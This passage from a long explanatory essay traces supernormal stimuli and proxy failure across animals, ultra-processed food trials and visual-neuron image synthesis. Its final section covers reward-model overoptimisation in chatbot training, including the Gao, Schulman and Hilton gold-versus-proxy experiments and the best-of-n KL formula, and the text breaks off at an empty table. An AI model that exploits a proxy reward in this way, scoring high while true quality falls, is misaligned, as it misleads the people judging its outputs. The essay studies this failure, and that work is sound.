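The best-known trap involves choosing a mate. Gwynne and Rentz (1983) described in *Beetles on the Bottle* how males of an Australian jewel beetle tried to mate with short brown beer bottles called stubbies. They suggested that the males responded to the colour of the glass and to small bumps on it, which reflected light much as the pits in the beetle's surface do.

After finding male beetles on several bottles, Gwynne and Rentz put four more bottles on open ground. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) quotes their finding that two of the bottles had attracted beetles within 30 minutes, and that a total of six males mounted them. None left until the researchers removed it. One male stayed on its bottle while ants bit its genitals.

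In an interview for Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, Rentz recalled that ants dragged beetles off the bottles and that the remains of many beetles lay around the more attractive bottles. The interview's general explanation for such mistakes is that sperm takes little energy to produce, so an occasional error does a male little harm. This explanation works for a male who soon gives up and looks elsewhere, but not for one who stays until ants kill him, because he loses every later chance to mate.

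Harm to individual males is therefore very likely, but Gwynne and Rentz did not measure it. They did not compare how long males lived, or how many females they fertilised, in places with and without bottles. They also did not vary the colour and the bumps separately. They offered no live female beside a bottle, so their observations show that a bottle is enough to trigger mating but not that males prefer it to a female.

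### Ways out of a trap

Learning is the quickest way to adjust, because an animal can change its behaviour within its own lifetime. To learn, it has to survive the mistake, connect the bad outcome with the choice and get another chance to choose. Some birds return to a site where they bred successfully and move after a failure. *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* warns that this may not be enough. A bird that leaves a bad site still needs a cue to choose the next one, and if it relies on the same false cue, it may do no better.

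The paper also notes that an animal gets only one chance in its life to respond to some traps. A mayfly on a road is in roughly that position, because adults live only briefly and a female that lays her eggs on asphalt cannot find out that they died.

Over generations, animals can also evolve a higher threshold, responding only to stronger cues, which helps against weak imitations. A mayfly that ignored surfaces polarising light by less than 40 per cent would ignore the dry road (31 per cent) but still land on the black plastic (55 per cent). It would also reject the stretches of its own creek that fall below 40 per cent. When the false object has a stronger cue than the real one, the animal needs an upper limit instead, which selection cannot favour until the population has met such objects. In courtship, a higher threshold can also backfire, because it favours males with even stronger signals.

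Animals could keep the old cue and add another that the false object lacks. For mayflies, that cue might be temperature. In the Hungarian study, the air was 25 to 26 °C above the road when swarming began and 20 to 22 °C above the creek. A mayfly that rejected warm surfaces could tell the two apart, but only if it could sense the difference at the right moment. Selection could increase the use of temperature only if mayflies differed genetically in how much they relied on it. The researchers saw no sign of this. Instead, the warmth kept mayflies swarming over the road for about 15 minutes longer.

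An animal can lose the preference altogether only if it can manage without it. A mayfly that no longer responded to polarised light would avoid the road but might also fail to find the creek. A female swordtail can lose interest in swords and still recognise a male by other features. In some species of that genus, females do not favour swords, although the preference is probably older than the sword. This shows that an exploited preference can disappear, but not that it disappeared because it harmed females. It could have faded by chance or because of selection on something else. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to know whether females who chose males with swords raised fewer or weaker young.

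All the evolutionary routes take time, and the population has to survive in the meantime. Suppose that 1 per cent of the females in a mayfly population inherit a tendency to avoid roads and pass it on to all their daughters. The avoiders lay all their eggs in water and leave 1.2 daughters each on average. The other females lose 30 per cent of their eggs to the road, so they leave only 0.84. The avoiders then take 13 generations to become half the population, which by that time has fallen to about a fifth of its original size but then recovers.

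If 90 per cent of the eggs are lost to the road instead, selection is much faster, and avoiders make up half the population after two generations. But one generation later, the population has fallen to about 2 per cent of its original size. If it started at 1,000, about 19 females remain, and one bad summer could wipe them out. Without any avoiders at the start, both populations die out.

The share of eggs laid on roads depends on how many roads there are and how attractive each one is. Hale, Treml and Swearer (2015), in *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps*, modelled populations spread over a network of habitat patches. Traps did the most damage when they made up a large part of the available habitat, strongly attracted animals and greatly reduced their fitness.

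### Fish that stopped biting but kept the attraction

The clearest evidence that animals can weaken a sensory trap comes from the goodeids, small live-bearing fish of central Mexico. Males of several species have a yellow band along the edge of the tail. When the tail ripples, the band looks like a wriggling worm or a damselfly larva, which these fish eat. Experiments on this band by Macías Garcia and Ramirez suggested to Stuart-Fox (2005, *Deception and the origin of honest signals*) that deceptive signals can become honest.

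Macías Garcia and Ramirez tested six fish species, three whose males have a conspicuous band and three whose males have a faint one or none. They painted bands on some males so they could compare all six species. Females of every species spent more time beside a male with a conspicuous band. Based on the fishes' family tree, this attraction appears to have evolved before the band.

In the species without a conspicuous band, both sexes also bit at banded tails. When offered a banded tail and a real damselfly larva, one of these species attacked the tail first, so the band was a supernormal stimulus for that fish.

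Fish from species whose males had conspicuous bands bit the bands much less, and two of those three species did not bite them at all in the main test. Their females still preferred banded males, so the feeding response had changed separately from the mating response. A single higher threshold for responding to anything yellow and wriggling would not explain this, because it should have weakened both responses.

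How the fish do this is unclear, and Macías Garcia and Ramirez said they had no evidence about the mechanism. The fish may need a stronger stimulus before they bite, or they may have become better at telling a tail from a larva. One of the species that had stopped biting started again when it saw the even more conspicuous tails of another species, which fits the first explanation.

The researchers measured how the band harms males. In one species, males had an average of 5.1 square millimetres of tail damage, mostly within the band, compared with 1.6 in females. After the researchers clipped males' fins, the males that regrew more tissue lost more weight. A male in poor condition may therefore struggle to keep his band intact. If so, females who respond to the band may now get useful information about a male's condition.

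The harm that females supposedly escaped is less certain. The researchers did not measure how much food a female lost by biting tails, or whether males with better bands fathered healthier young. The pattern fits an escape from a sensory trap very well, but they inferred the sequence of events by comparing living species, some of them closely related, and did not watch a population change.

### Changing the surface instead of the insect

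Mayflies may not have the time or the variation to evolve to avoid artificial surfaces, so researchers have tried to make these surfaces look less like water. Solar panels are an obvious target because their smooth, dark covers polarise light strongly. Enviweb, a Czech environmental news site, summarises a 2010 experiment in which Horváth and colleagues divided panels with a white grid. The grid covered about 1.8 per cent of each panel's area and made the panels less attractive to aquatic insects. The researchers did not measure the effect on reproduction.

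Another possible fix is an anti-reflective coating, which has the advantage of not blocking any light. Fritz and colleagues report that one commercial anti-reflective glass attracted fewer horseflies than smooth glass did, but far more mayflies of certain kinds. They suggest that the glass may have resembled perfectly calm water, where those mayflies prefer to lay. A fix tested on only one species could therefore make the trap worse for another.

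Fritz and colleagues copied the texture of rose petals, a dense array of microscopic cones, into a clear plastic cover. When they laid a black sheet with this cover on a road near swarming mayflies, none landed on it. They then added a smooth black sheet and a petal-textured sheet under glass. The mayflies landed most on the smooth sheet, less on the glass-covered one and hardly at all on the textured sheet without glass.

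Under light from the open sky, the bare petal texture polarised reflections by about 40 per cent, the glass-covered sheet by 94 per cent and the smooth plastic by about 95 per cent. The glass-covered sheet still attracted fewer mayflies than the smooth plastic, so something this measurement doesn't capture must affect their choice. The texture also lets more sunlight into a solar cell, especially when the sun is low, which gives manufacturers a reason to use it besides protecting mayflies.

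These covers remove the false cue without changing the insect's preference, whereas engineers who retrain a reward model change the model's preference. That makes the covers useful for species that can't learn or evolve quickly enough, but every new kind of shiny surface needs its own fix. Fritz and colleagues counted landings, not surviving eggs. A mayfly that ignores a panel can't lay eggs on it, but its eggs will survive only if it then finds water and not a road.

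## Engineered food as a human case

People choose food much as a mayfly chooses where to lay its eggs, by cues that usually accompany what they need. Nobody can taste whether a meal will keep them healthy, so people rely on sugar, salt and fat, which almost anyone can taste. In her 2010 book *Supernormal Stimuli*, the psychologist Deirdre Barrett argued that human tastes evolved to guide people to scarce nutrients. She also argued that manufactured products now trigger those tastes more strongly than natural food does, which would make these products an evolutionary trap that people built for themselves.

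Controlled trials now provide good evidence that some manufactured diets make people eat more, but much weaker evidence for Barrett's explanation, because people can eat more of a food without finding it more attractive.

### Ultra-processed and hyper-palatable food

Most of the research concerns ultra-processed food. The term comes from NOVA, a system that Carlos Monteiro and colleagues developed to classify food by the extent and purpose of its processing. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* (O’Neill, 2026) describes its four groups. The first contains foods such as vegetables, eggs and milk. The second contains cooking ingredients such as oil and salt, and the third contains foods processed in simple ways, such as cheese and canned fish. The fourth contains ultra-processed foods, which manufacturers make from substances that home cooks rarely use, such as high-fructose corn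 syrup, emulsifiers and flavourings. This group includes soft drinks, as well as most breakfast cereals and mass-produced breads.

Hyper-palatable food is a separate category, which depends on what the food contains and not on who made it. Oosterlinck and Segers (2026), in *From scarcity to ultra-processed foods*, give the thresholds that Tera Fazzino and colleagues proposed. A food is hyper-palatable if it meets any of these:

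- more than 25 per cent of its calories come from fat, and sodium makes up at least 0.30 per cent of its weight
- more than 20 per cent of its calories come from fat and more than 20 per cent from sugar
- more than 40 per cent of its calories come from carbohydrate, and sodium makes up at least 0.20 per cent of its weight.

Most ultra-processed foods are also hyper-palatable, and vice versa. In American data from 1988 to 2018, between 68 and 78 per cent of ultra-processed foods were hyper-palatable, and about 70 per cent of hyper-palatable foods were ultra-processed. Diet cola is an exception because it is ultra-processed but has practically no calories, so it can't be hyper-palatable. Potatoes mashed at home can be hyper-palatable without being ultra-processed. For example, 200 grams of potato mashed with 20 grams of butter and 2 grams of salt gets nearly half its calories from fat and is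 about 0.35 per cent sodium by weight.

A food can meet both definitions without being a supernormal stimulus. Monteiro's system doesn't classify foods by how people respond to them. Fazzino's team derived its thresholds from foods that earlier papers had described as hyper-palatable, not from tests of whether people respond more strongly to those foods than to natural ones.

### Trials that let people eat as much as they liked

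*Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known trial. Twenty adults with stable weight lived in a research hospital for four weeks, spending two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order. At each meal they received about twice the food they were likely to need and ate as much as they wanted. The researchers matched the two diets, as served, for calories, fat, carbohydrate, protein, sugar, sodium and fibre.

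People ate 508 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed one, according to *Ultra-processed foods consumption and health-related outcomes*, a systematic review. Carbohydrate supplied about 280 of the extra calories and fat about 230, while protein intake hardly changed. People gained an average of 0.9 kg on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg on the unprocessed one. The review criticizes Hall's team for not explaining who classified the foods or how they checked the classification. This could hardly have produced so large a difference.

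If the ultra-processed food had been a supernormal stimulus in Barrett's sense, people should have liked it more. Participants rated the two diets as equally pleasant, which *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing?* counts as evidence against hyper-palatability as the cause of overeating. Ratings are a crude measure, because a person might give two meals the same score but find one harder to stop eating. Still, the best-known trial in the field provides no direct evidence that people found the food they overate more attractive.

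Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, tested whether processing still matters when the diet is otherwise healthy. They recruited 55 hospital staff in England with overweight or obesity, 50 of them women, who normally got about two-thirds of their calories from ultra-processed food. Each was to spend eight weeks on a minimally processed diet and eight on an ultra-processed one, with a four-week break between them. Both diets followed the British government's Eatwell Guide, so the ultra-processed one included enough fibre, fruit and vegetables. The researchers delivered about 4,000 kcal of food a day to participants' homes and told them to eat as much or as little as they liked.

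People lost 2.06 per cent of their body weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05 per cent on the ultra-processed one. The difference of about one percentage point had a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.14 to 1.87, so it could be very small. Fat mass fell by about a kilogram more on the minimally processed diet, and triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, fell modestly more. But LDL cholesterol, the kind doctors try to lower, fell more on the ultra-processed diet.

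In this trial, unlike Hall's, people may have eaten less of the minimally processed food because they liked it less. They rated its flavours and tastes lower. Ten people withdrew while on the minimally processed diet, and none while on the other. Participants also found the minimally processed meals less satisfactory to receive and prepare, so taste may not be why the ten left.

Some people have lost weight on a diet of ultra-processed food even when they could eat as much as they wanted, so such a diet does not always cause weight gain. This complicates any claim about the whole category. It does not show that ultra-processed food is harmless, because these people had already been eating plenty of it in less healthy forms.

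Researchers have since tried to find out which properties of the food matter. O'Neill summarises trials by Hamano and colleagues in Japan, Rego and colleagues in the United States, Teo and colleagues in Singapore, and Hägele and colleagues in Germany. Forde, Heuven and colleagues ran another in the Netherlands, reported in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* (2025).

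| Trial | People and length | What differed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamano | 9 men, 7 days on each diet | Processing | 814 kcal a day more, and 1.1 kg more weight gain, on the ultra-processed diet |
| Rego | 27 adults, 14 days on each diet | Processing, with calories held fixed until a final buffet | No overall difference in how much people ate at the buffet |
| Teo | 50 adults, four lunches | Texture and processing, varied separately | People ate 21 to 26 per cent less when the food was hard |
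| Hägele | 21 adults analysed, 54 hours on each diet | Protein, at 30 or 13 per cent of energy; both diets ultra-processed | 196 kcal a day less on the high-protein diet |
| Forde and colleagues | 41 adults, 14 days on each diet | Texture; both diets ultra-processed | 369 kcal a day less on the diet that took longer to eat |

Hamano's trial repeats Hall's result in a very small group. Rego's trial suggests that two weeks of ultra-processed food does not increase people's appetite afterwards, so whatever makes them overeat probably acts during the meal. Participants aged 18 to 21 did eat more at the buffet after the ultra-processed diet, but the whole trial had only 27 people, so a difference in one age group could easily be due to chance.

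### Energy density

Hall's team matched the two diets for energy density, the number of calories per gram, only when they counted the drinks. In *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 1,680 meals from the trial, leaving out drinks and snacks. They found that the ultra-processed food that people ate had 1.96 kcal per gram, and the unprocessed food only 1.08.

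People ate an average of 424 grams (830 kcal) at an ultra-processed meal and 666 grams (719 kcal) at an unprocessed one. If they had eaten only 424 grams of the unprocessed food, they would have got about 460 kcal. Eating more of it closed about 70 per cent of the gap between 460 and 830 kcal. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?*, another reanalysis of Hall's meals, also reports that people are sensitive to the calories in energy-rich meals.

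But people compensate poorly when an experimenter secretly changes a meal's energy density, according to *The sustained effect of texture-based eating rate on food intake*. Both findings could be right if people judge calories partly by what they recognise. Someone who knows that cheese is filling may take a smaller piece, but that knowledge doesn't help them adjust for oil hidden in a sauce.

The figure of 1.08 kcal per gram also reflects what people chose from the tray. More than half the weight they ate on the unprocessed diet came from foods below 1 kcal per gram, mostly fruit and vegetables. Brunstrom and colleagues suggest that people ate so much of these foods because they were seeking vitamins and minerals as well as calories. If so, people's tastes work rather well for them when the food is ordinary. However, participants ate 99 per cent of the blueberries and only 25 per cent of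 the side salad, which a liking for sweet fruit would explain at least as well as a search for vitamins.

None of the trials in the table changed energy density alone. Short laboratory studies have found that people eat more calories when their food is more energy-dense, but Oosterlinck and Segers say researchers still need to confirm this over long periods in ordinary life.

### Protein

Protein dilution is an attractive explanation for Hall's result because the extra calories came from carbohydrate and fat. According to the protein leverage hypothesis, people eat until they have had enough protein. If manufacturers dilute the protein with cheap starch and oil, people have to eat more food to get enough.

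Under this hypothesis, a small fall in the proportion of protein in the diet can cause a large rise in energy intake. Suppose someone needs 350 kcal of protein a day. They must eat about 2,190 kcal in total if protein supplies 16 per cent of their energy, about 2,330 at 15 per cent, and 2,500 at 14 per cent. A fall from 15 or 16 per cent to 14, the kind of reduction O'Neill discusses, would add about 170 to 310 kcal a day, or a third to three-fifths of the difference Hall's team measured.

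Hägele's trial comes closest to isolating the effect of protein, because it compared two ultra-processed diets matched for energy, fat, fibre and how good they tasted. The first diet got 13 per cent of its energy from protein, and the second got 30 per cent, with less carbohydrate. People ate an average of 196 kcal a day less on the second diet, though intake varied widely from person to person, and they still ate more energy than they used. The drop was much smaller than it would be if people ate to a fixed protein target, since someone who ate 2,500 kcal of the first diet would then need less than 1,100 kcal of the second.

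The strict form of the hypothesis therefore fails, at least over 54 hours. A weaker form could still be true, in which people eat more when protein is short but don't stop eating when it is plentiful. To test that, researchers would need to lower protein below its usual level and keep everything else the same.

### Eating speed

Soft food takes less chewing, so people can swallow more of it before they begin to feel full. In Hall's trial, people ate 48 kcal a minute on the ultra-processed diet and 31 on the unprocessed one. These rates depend on energy density as well as eating speed, since a mouthful of denser food contains more calories.

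Forde and colleagues compared two diets, one of which had textures that make people eat slowly. The diets had the same energy density, portion size and total calories served, and people found them equally pleasant. Both were at least 94 per cent ultra-processed. On weekdays, participants ate in cubicles at the university, where the researchers weighed the leftovers and timed the meals on video. People ate 369 kcal a day less on the slow diet, and the difference lasted for the full two weeks. They lost 0.43 kg of fat on that diet, though their body weight did not differ between the two.

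The diets also differed in fat and protein. Fat supplied 22 per cent of the energy in the slow diet and 33 per cent in the fast one, while protein supplied 21 and 16 per cent. Under the strict protein hypothesis, the protein gap alone could explain the whole result, but Forde and colleagues report that macronutrient intake did not account for it. Hägele's trial also gives reason to doubt the protein explanation, because a much larger change in protein there had only about half the effect.

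Teo's trial avoids much of this difficulty by using four lunches, a soft and a hard version of both an ultra-processed and a minimally processed meal. People ate less when the food was harder, in both kinds of meal. The largest gap in intake, about 300 kcal, was between the soft ultra-processed lunch and the hard minimally processed one. A single lunch can't show whether people make up the difference later, but the 11-day texture trial mentioned above found no sign that they do.

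Eating speed is therefore the best-supported of the proposed mechanisms, but a food doesn't have to be factory-made to be consumed quickly. People consume ultra-processed foods at an average of 69 kcal a minute and unprocessed foods at 36, according to Oosterlinck and Segers. But people drink fresh whole milk and orange juice at 230 to 240 kcal a minute, almost as fast as chocolate milk at 249.

### Fat and carbohydrate together

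Few natural foods contain a lot of both fat and carbohydrate. Nuts are mostly fat and fruit is mostly sugar. Milk, including human milk, is an exception, so the combination is not entirely new to humans, but adult hunter-gatherers would seldom have encountered it.

In 2018 Alexandra DiFeliceantonio and colleagues reported that people value foods combining fat and carbohydrate more than equally caloric foods that consist mainly of one. Brunstrom and colleagues, who describe later replications in Britain and the United States, give the example of a croissant, which is more rewarding than cheese or pretzels with the same number of calories. The usual explanation is that fat and carbohydrate activate separate reward pathways, and that activating both together has a greater effect than the sum of their separate effects.

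Food that combines fat and carbohydrate is the closest thing in human nutrition to the Groningen gull experiments, in which researchers put together attractive features that no real egg had together. The gulls' preferences for separate features added up, but people seem to value fat and carbohydrate together more than the sum of the two.

Experiments on rats extend the finding from how much food is valued to how much is eaten. In *Snack food intake in ad libitum fed rats*, the animals already had as much ordinary food as they wanted. A mixture of fat and carbohydrate made them eat about as much as crushed potato chips did, but neither ingredient did so alone. In people, the effect may depend on body weight. Perszyk, Hutelin and colleagues (2021), in *Fat and Carbohydrate Interact to Potentiate Food Reward in Healthy Weight*, found it in people of healthy weight but not in those with overweight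 or obesity. It could still help explain how people first gain weight, but it does not explain well why people who already have obesity keep overeating.

Brunstrom and colleagues looked for the combination in Hall's meals. They gave every food a blend index,

1 − |2*x* − 1|,

where *x* is carbohydrate's share of the energy that comes from carbohydrate and fat together. A food with 200 kcal from each scores 1, one with 300 kcal from carbohydrate and 100 from fat scores 0.5, and pure sugar or pure oil scores 0.

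At lunch, the individual ultra-processed items people ate scored 0.65 on average, and the unprocessed items scored 0.43. Whole lunches scored higher, at 0.82 and 0.74 respectively, because people chose both starchy and fatty items. When given unprocessed ingredients, people put together most of the blend themselves.

Meals with a more even blend of fat and carbohydrate also contained more calories. The blend may make people eat more, but hunger could also explain the link, because a hungry person takes more items from the tray and a meal with more items is more likely to include both. None of the feeding trials described here changed the blend alone, so its effect on how much people eat over days or weeks is still uncertain.

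### A milkshake in the brain scanner

Some researchers argue that fat and sugar together cause an unusually large release of dopamine, a chemical involved in reward and motivation, much as addictive drugs do. Darcey, Guo and colleagues tested this in 50 adults (*Brain dopamine responses to ultra-processed milkshakes are highly variable*, 2024 preprint, published in a journal in 2025). They injected a radioactive tracer that attaches to dopamine receptors. Dopamine competes with the tracer for those receptors, so less of the tracer attaches when the brain releases dopamine.

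Each person had one scan after fasting overnight and another starting 30 minutes after they began drinking a vanilla milkshake high in fat and sugar. The average amount of attached tracer was the same in both scans. The response varied a lot from person to person and was not significantly related to body fat.

The result is strong evidence against a dopamine response as large as that produced by stimulant drugs, which reduce the attached tracer by roughly 10 to 20 per cent. It does not rule out a smaller response. Nicotine reduces the attached tracer by only about 5 per cent, and some studies using this method have missed its effect. The second scan also began too late to measure the response while people were tasting the milkshake. A pilot study by Carnell, Steele and colleagues (2023), *Milkshake Acutely Stimulates Dopamine Release in Ventral and Dorsal Striatum*, did report a release.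 Darcey and colleagues suspect that positive findings in earlier, smaller samples were due to chance.

People whose dopamine appeared to rise had liked the milkshake more, and people with larger responses later ate more chocolate chip cookies at a buffet. Darcey's team treated these links as exploratory, and across the whole group dopamine was not significantly related to how pleasant people found the milkshake. The study also had no natural food for comparison, so even a large response could not have shown that milkshakes are more rewarding than, for example, ripe fruit.

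### Extreme cue, new combination or plain abundance

People could overeat manufactured food because one of its cues is more extreme than anything in nature, because it combines cues that rarely occur together, or because there is so much of it. Only the first two could make the food a supernormal stimulus. If people respond to a biscuit just as strongly as they would to a wild fig, but biscuits are always within reach, they are encountering a normal stimulus more often.

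An extreme value of a single cue is the least likely explanation. Honey is about 80 per cent sugar, far more than any soft drink. Ultra-processed foods average about 2 kcal per gram, while nuts have about 6. Oosterlinck and Segers examined nine properties that people commonly associate with ultra-processed food, from palatability to shelf life. They found that none of the nine sharply separates it from other food, though ultra-processed foods score higher on average and combine more of the properties. Oosterlinck and Segers therefore see these foods as a continuation of what cooks have done for thousands of years.

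A new combination of nutrients is a more plausible supernormal stimulus, and fat with carbohydrate is the best candidate. The evidence from people is about how much they value such foods, and only rats clearly ate more because of the combination. Buttered bread also combines fat with carbohydrate, so it would count as a supernormal stimulus too if the combination is one.

Soft, energy-dense food is also an unusual combination, but people probably overeat it because the signal to stop is too weak, not because the attraction is too strong. People stop eating partly in response to chewing and bulk, which are a fair guide to energy intake with most unprocessed food. Soft, dense food provides much less of both per calorie. This would explain why Hall's participants ate more of a diet that they liked no better. It still resembles extremal Goodhart, since a proxy fails under unusual conditions,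 but it is nearly the opposite of a gull trying to cover a giant egg, where the cue is too strong.

Abundance cannot explain the difference between Hall's two diets. Both were free and provided twice as much food as people needed, yet people lost weight on one. Outside a hospital, abundance probably matters a lot. O'Neill cites a comparison in which 2,000 kcal a day cost $106 a week from ultra-processed food and $151 from less processed food. Advertising, long shelf life and sale in petrol stations also affect how often people eat something, regardless of its taste. A trial that delivers every meal free removes most of these influences, so it can't measure how much of the rise in obesity they explain.

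### When misleading sweetness is the point

Whether overeating counts as a failure depends on the goal. John and colleagues mention the idea that gaining weight easily was once an advantage, because stored fat helped people through hard times. Hall's participants did well on the ultra-processed diet by that standard, but badly if the goal is to avoid heart disease and diabetes, although the trials were too short to measure either. The evidence on disease comes mostly from studies of what people choose to eat, and O'Neill describes its certainty as weak to moderate.

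The sweetener aspartame is a clearer example. Sweetness is a proxy for energy because sugars have the right shape to activate certain receptors on the tongue. Aspartame activates the same receptors, and John and colleagues put its effect at 200 times that of ordinary sugar. A manufacturer can therefore sweeten a drink with so little of it that the drink has almost no calories.

A diet cola made with a sweetener 200 times as sweet as sugar tastes about as sweet as an ordinary cola, so it need not be a supernormal stimulus. It is more like the sprayed leaves in Robertson and Hutto's example, which look no greener than usual but have no insects on them.

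Diet cola tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. That would be disastrous for a starving person with nothing else to consume, but it is why someone trying to lose weight buys the drink. John and colleagues call the second case proxy appropriation, in which a system uses the failure of a lower-level proxy to serve a higher-level goal. Sweetness receptors evolved to detect energy, and the dieter uses them to enjoy sweetness without it.

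The higher-level goal may also belong to someone other than the customer. John and colleagues suggest that fast-food companies profit from products that disrupt the signals between gut and brain. A burger that is bad for the customer's health can therefore still meet the company's goal of making money. Customers who choose diet drinks to control their weight may not succeed either, as O'Neill describes the evidence on sweeteners and weight as mixed.

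### Faces and sexual images

Barrett applied the idea to much more than food, including cute faces, pornography, television and war. The evidence is strongest for infant faces. In 2009 Melanie Glocker and colleagues altered photographs of babies to give them rounder faces, higher foreheads and larger eyes. Adults rated these faces as cuter and said they felt more inclined to look after the babies. This is controlled evidence that the features affect people's responses, but ratings of photographs do not show that anyone neglects a real child for a doll or a cartoon. The claim about pornography is mostly conjecture. People respond to sexual images, but researchers would need to show that the response is stronger than to a real partner before calling the images supernormal, and that the images leave people worse off before calling them a trap. Studies that only compare heavy users with other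 people cannot show that the images cause harm, because loneliness or an unhappy relationship could be a cause of heavy use rather than a result.

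## Learned models driven beyond their training inputs

The Groningen researchers built their supernormal egg by hand, one feature at a time. A computer can search thousands of features at once if it has a score for each attempt. That score can come from the response of a nerve cell in a monkey's brain or from a reward model trained to judge a chatbot's answers.

### Images bred for a single cell

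Researchers at Harvard built a search of this kind, called XDream. It starts with 20 to 40 random lists of numbers. An image generator, which is a neural network trained on photographs, turns each list into a picture. A genetic algorithm keeps the lists whose pictures drew the strongest responses from the target cell, mixes and alters them to make new lists, and begins the next round. The search uses only the strength of the target's responses, so it can run without any information about how the target works.

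Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, tested the image-search method on units in image-recognition networks, because nobody can show a living neuron a million photographs for comparison. One unit had learned to detect goldfish. Of more than 1.4 million photographs, the one that activated it most showed a goldfish, with an activation of 40.55. After trying 10,000 pictures, the search had produced one with an activation of 72.42, about 1.8 times as high. Xiao and Kreiman call an image a super stimulus if it activates the unit more than any photograph in the collection does.

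That is close to the definition of a supernormal stimulus, but the result depends on which photographs are in the collection. The best of 10,000 photographs drawn at random activated the goldfish unit to only 30.67, a quarter less than the best of the full 1.4 million. An image can therefore look supernormal just because a small collection lacks a photograph that activates the unit as strongly.

In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) searched for images that made cells in the inferior temporal cortex of six macaques fire strongly. This region responds to complex objects. Each monkey kept its eyes on a fixed point while pictures appeared for a tenth of a second each. The researchers counted how often the cells fired and used the counts to score the pictures. A session could run for 250 rounds over one to three hours.

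The synthetic images became more effective in almost all of the 46 experiments. Ponce and colleagues compared the strongest response to any synthetic image with the strongest response to any natural one. The two differed clearly in 25 of the 46 experiments, and in 24 of those the synthetic image produced the stronger response.

The best images from the search were unrealistic. Among photographs, one cell responded most to those of monkeys' heads and torsos, and on three different days the search for that cell produced a brown shape topped by a smaller pink or brown patch with dark spots. At one of the few sites where photographs drew stronger responses than the search's images, the most effective photograph showed a member of the animal-care staff in a mask and gown, whom the monkey saw every day.

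In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used an artificial network as a model of the monkey's visual system. They used it to design images that would excite particular parts of that system, then showed the images to monkeys. The images pushed activity in V4, an intermediate visual area, beyond the levels that occur naturally. The model's predictions were therefore still useful for images unlike ordinary photographs.

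The experiments measured firing rates, so they don't show that the monkeys made a mistake. A cell that fires unusually fast for a tenth of a second does the animal no obvious harm.

### When a model does the scoring

Finding images that strongly activate a brain region is much easier with a model of the brain than with a real brain, but the model can be wrong. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) used a model that predicts the brain activity a scanner would record while a person watches a video. They optimised images to raise the predicted response in chosen regions, including the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects. Because they had access to the model's inner workings, they could calculate how to change each image to raise the prediction, and they did this for 3,000 steps.

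The best greyscale image contained recognisable facial features, and the model predicted a response of 0.339 to it, compared with 0.080 for a photograph of a real face. But Bladon and Bent did not show the image to anyone in a scanner. The face area might really respond more strongly to it, or the model might be wrong about an image very different from its training videos. They also used only one photograph, and another face might have scored higher.

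When Bladon and Bent let the search use colour, it added a fine pink and teal texture to the face. They describe this texture as adversarial, meaning it raised the model's prediction without making the picture more like a face, so at least part of the effect in the colour version came from the model.

Bashivan and colleagues could check their model by showing monkeys the images. Engineers who optimise a chatbot against a model of human judgement need a similar check, because a high score could mean that people would like the answer or that the model's prediction is wrong.

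### From human comparisons to a score

To train a reward model, engineers first ask people to read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. They then train a model to give each answer a score *r*, usually on the assumption that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*ᴀ − *r*ʙ))).

If answers A and B have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50 per cent chance that a person will prefer A. If A scores 2 points higher, the predicted chance is about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the choices people made. The model can then score answers that nobody has compared.

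Engineers can use the scores in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the policy generates *n* answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

With either method, the outputs move away from those of the starting policy, and the reward model may have to score answers unlike any that people compared. Researchers usually measure this change by the KL divergence. For each output, they take the logarithm of how many times more likely the new policy is to produce it than the starting policy, then average over the new policy's outputs. The result is zero if the two policies behave identically.

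### A stand-in for human judges

Measuring how far one can optimise against a reward model before the answers get worse would take an enormous number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large reward model, the gold model, in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised policies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

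The gold model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

Gao and colleagues fitted a simple curve to the gold score for each method. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the curves are

best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

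reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*).

A score of 0 means the policy is no better than the starting policy. The constants α and β depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. Roughly, α determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β determines how strongly the curve bends back down.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" presents a best-of-*n* formula that was chosen using results for up to 1,000 samples and then tested on up to 60,000. The prediction held, which makes the formula more convincing than one fitted to all the data at once. The paper's formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting point, where it gives an infinite slope.

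### Best-of-*n* with invented numbers

For best-of-*n*, one can calculate the KL divergence without knowing anything about the policy. Rank all the starting policy's possible answers by proxy score, and let *u* be an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The best of *n* answers lands at position *u* with density *nu*ⁿ⁻¹, while a single answer is equally likely to land anywhere. The KL divergence is the average of ln(*nu*ⁿ⁻¹) over the selected answers. Since the average of ln *u* is −1/*n*, the result is

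KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*,

as long as no two answers tie.

Now let α = 1 and β = 0.25, so that the gold score is *d* − 0.25*d*².

| Distance *d* | KL divergence | Samples *n* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
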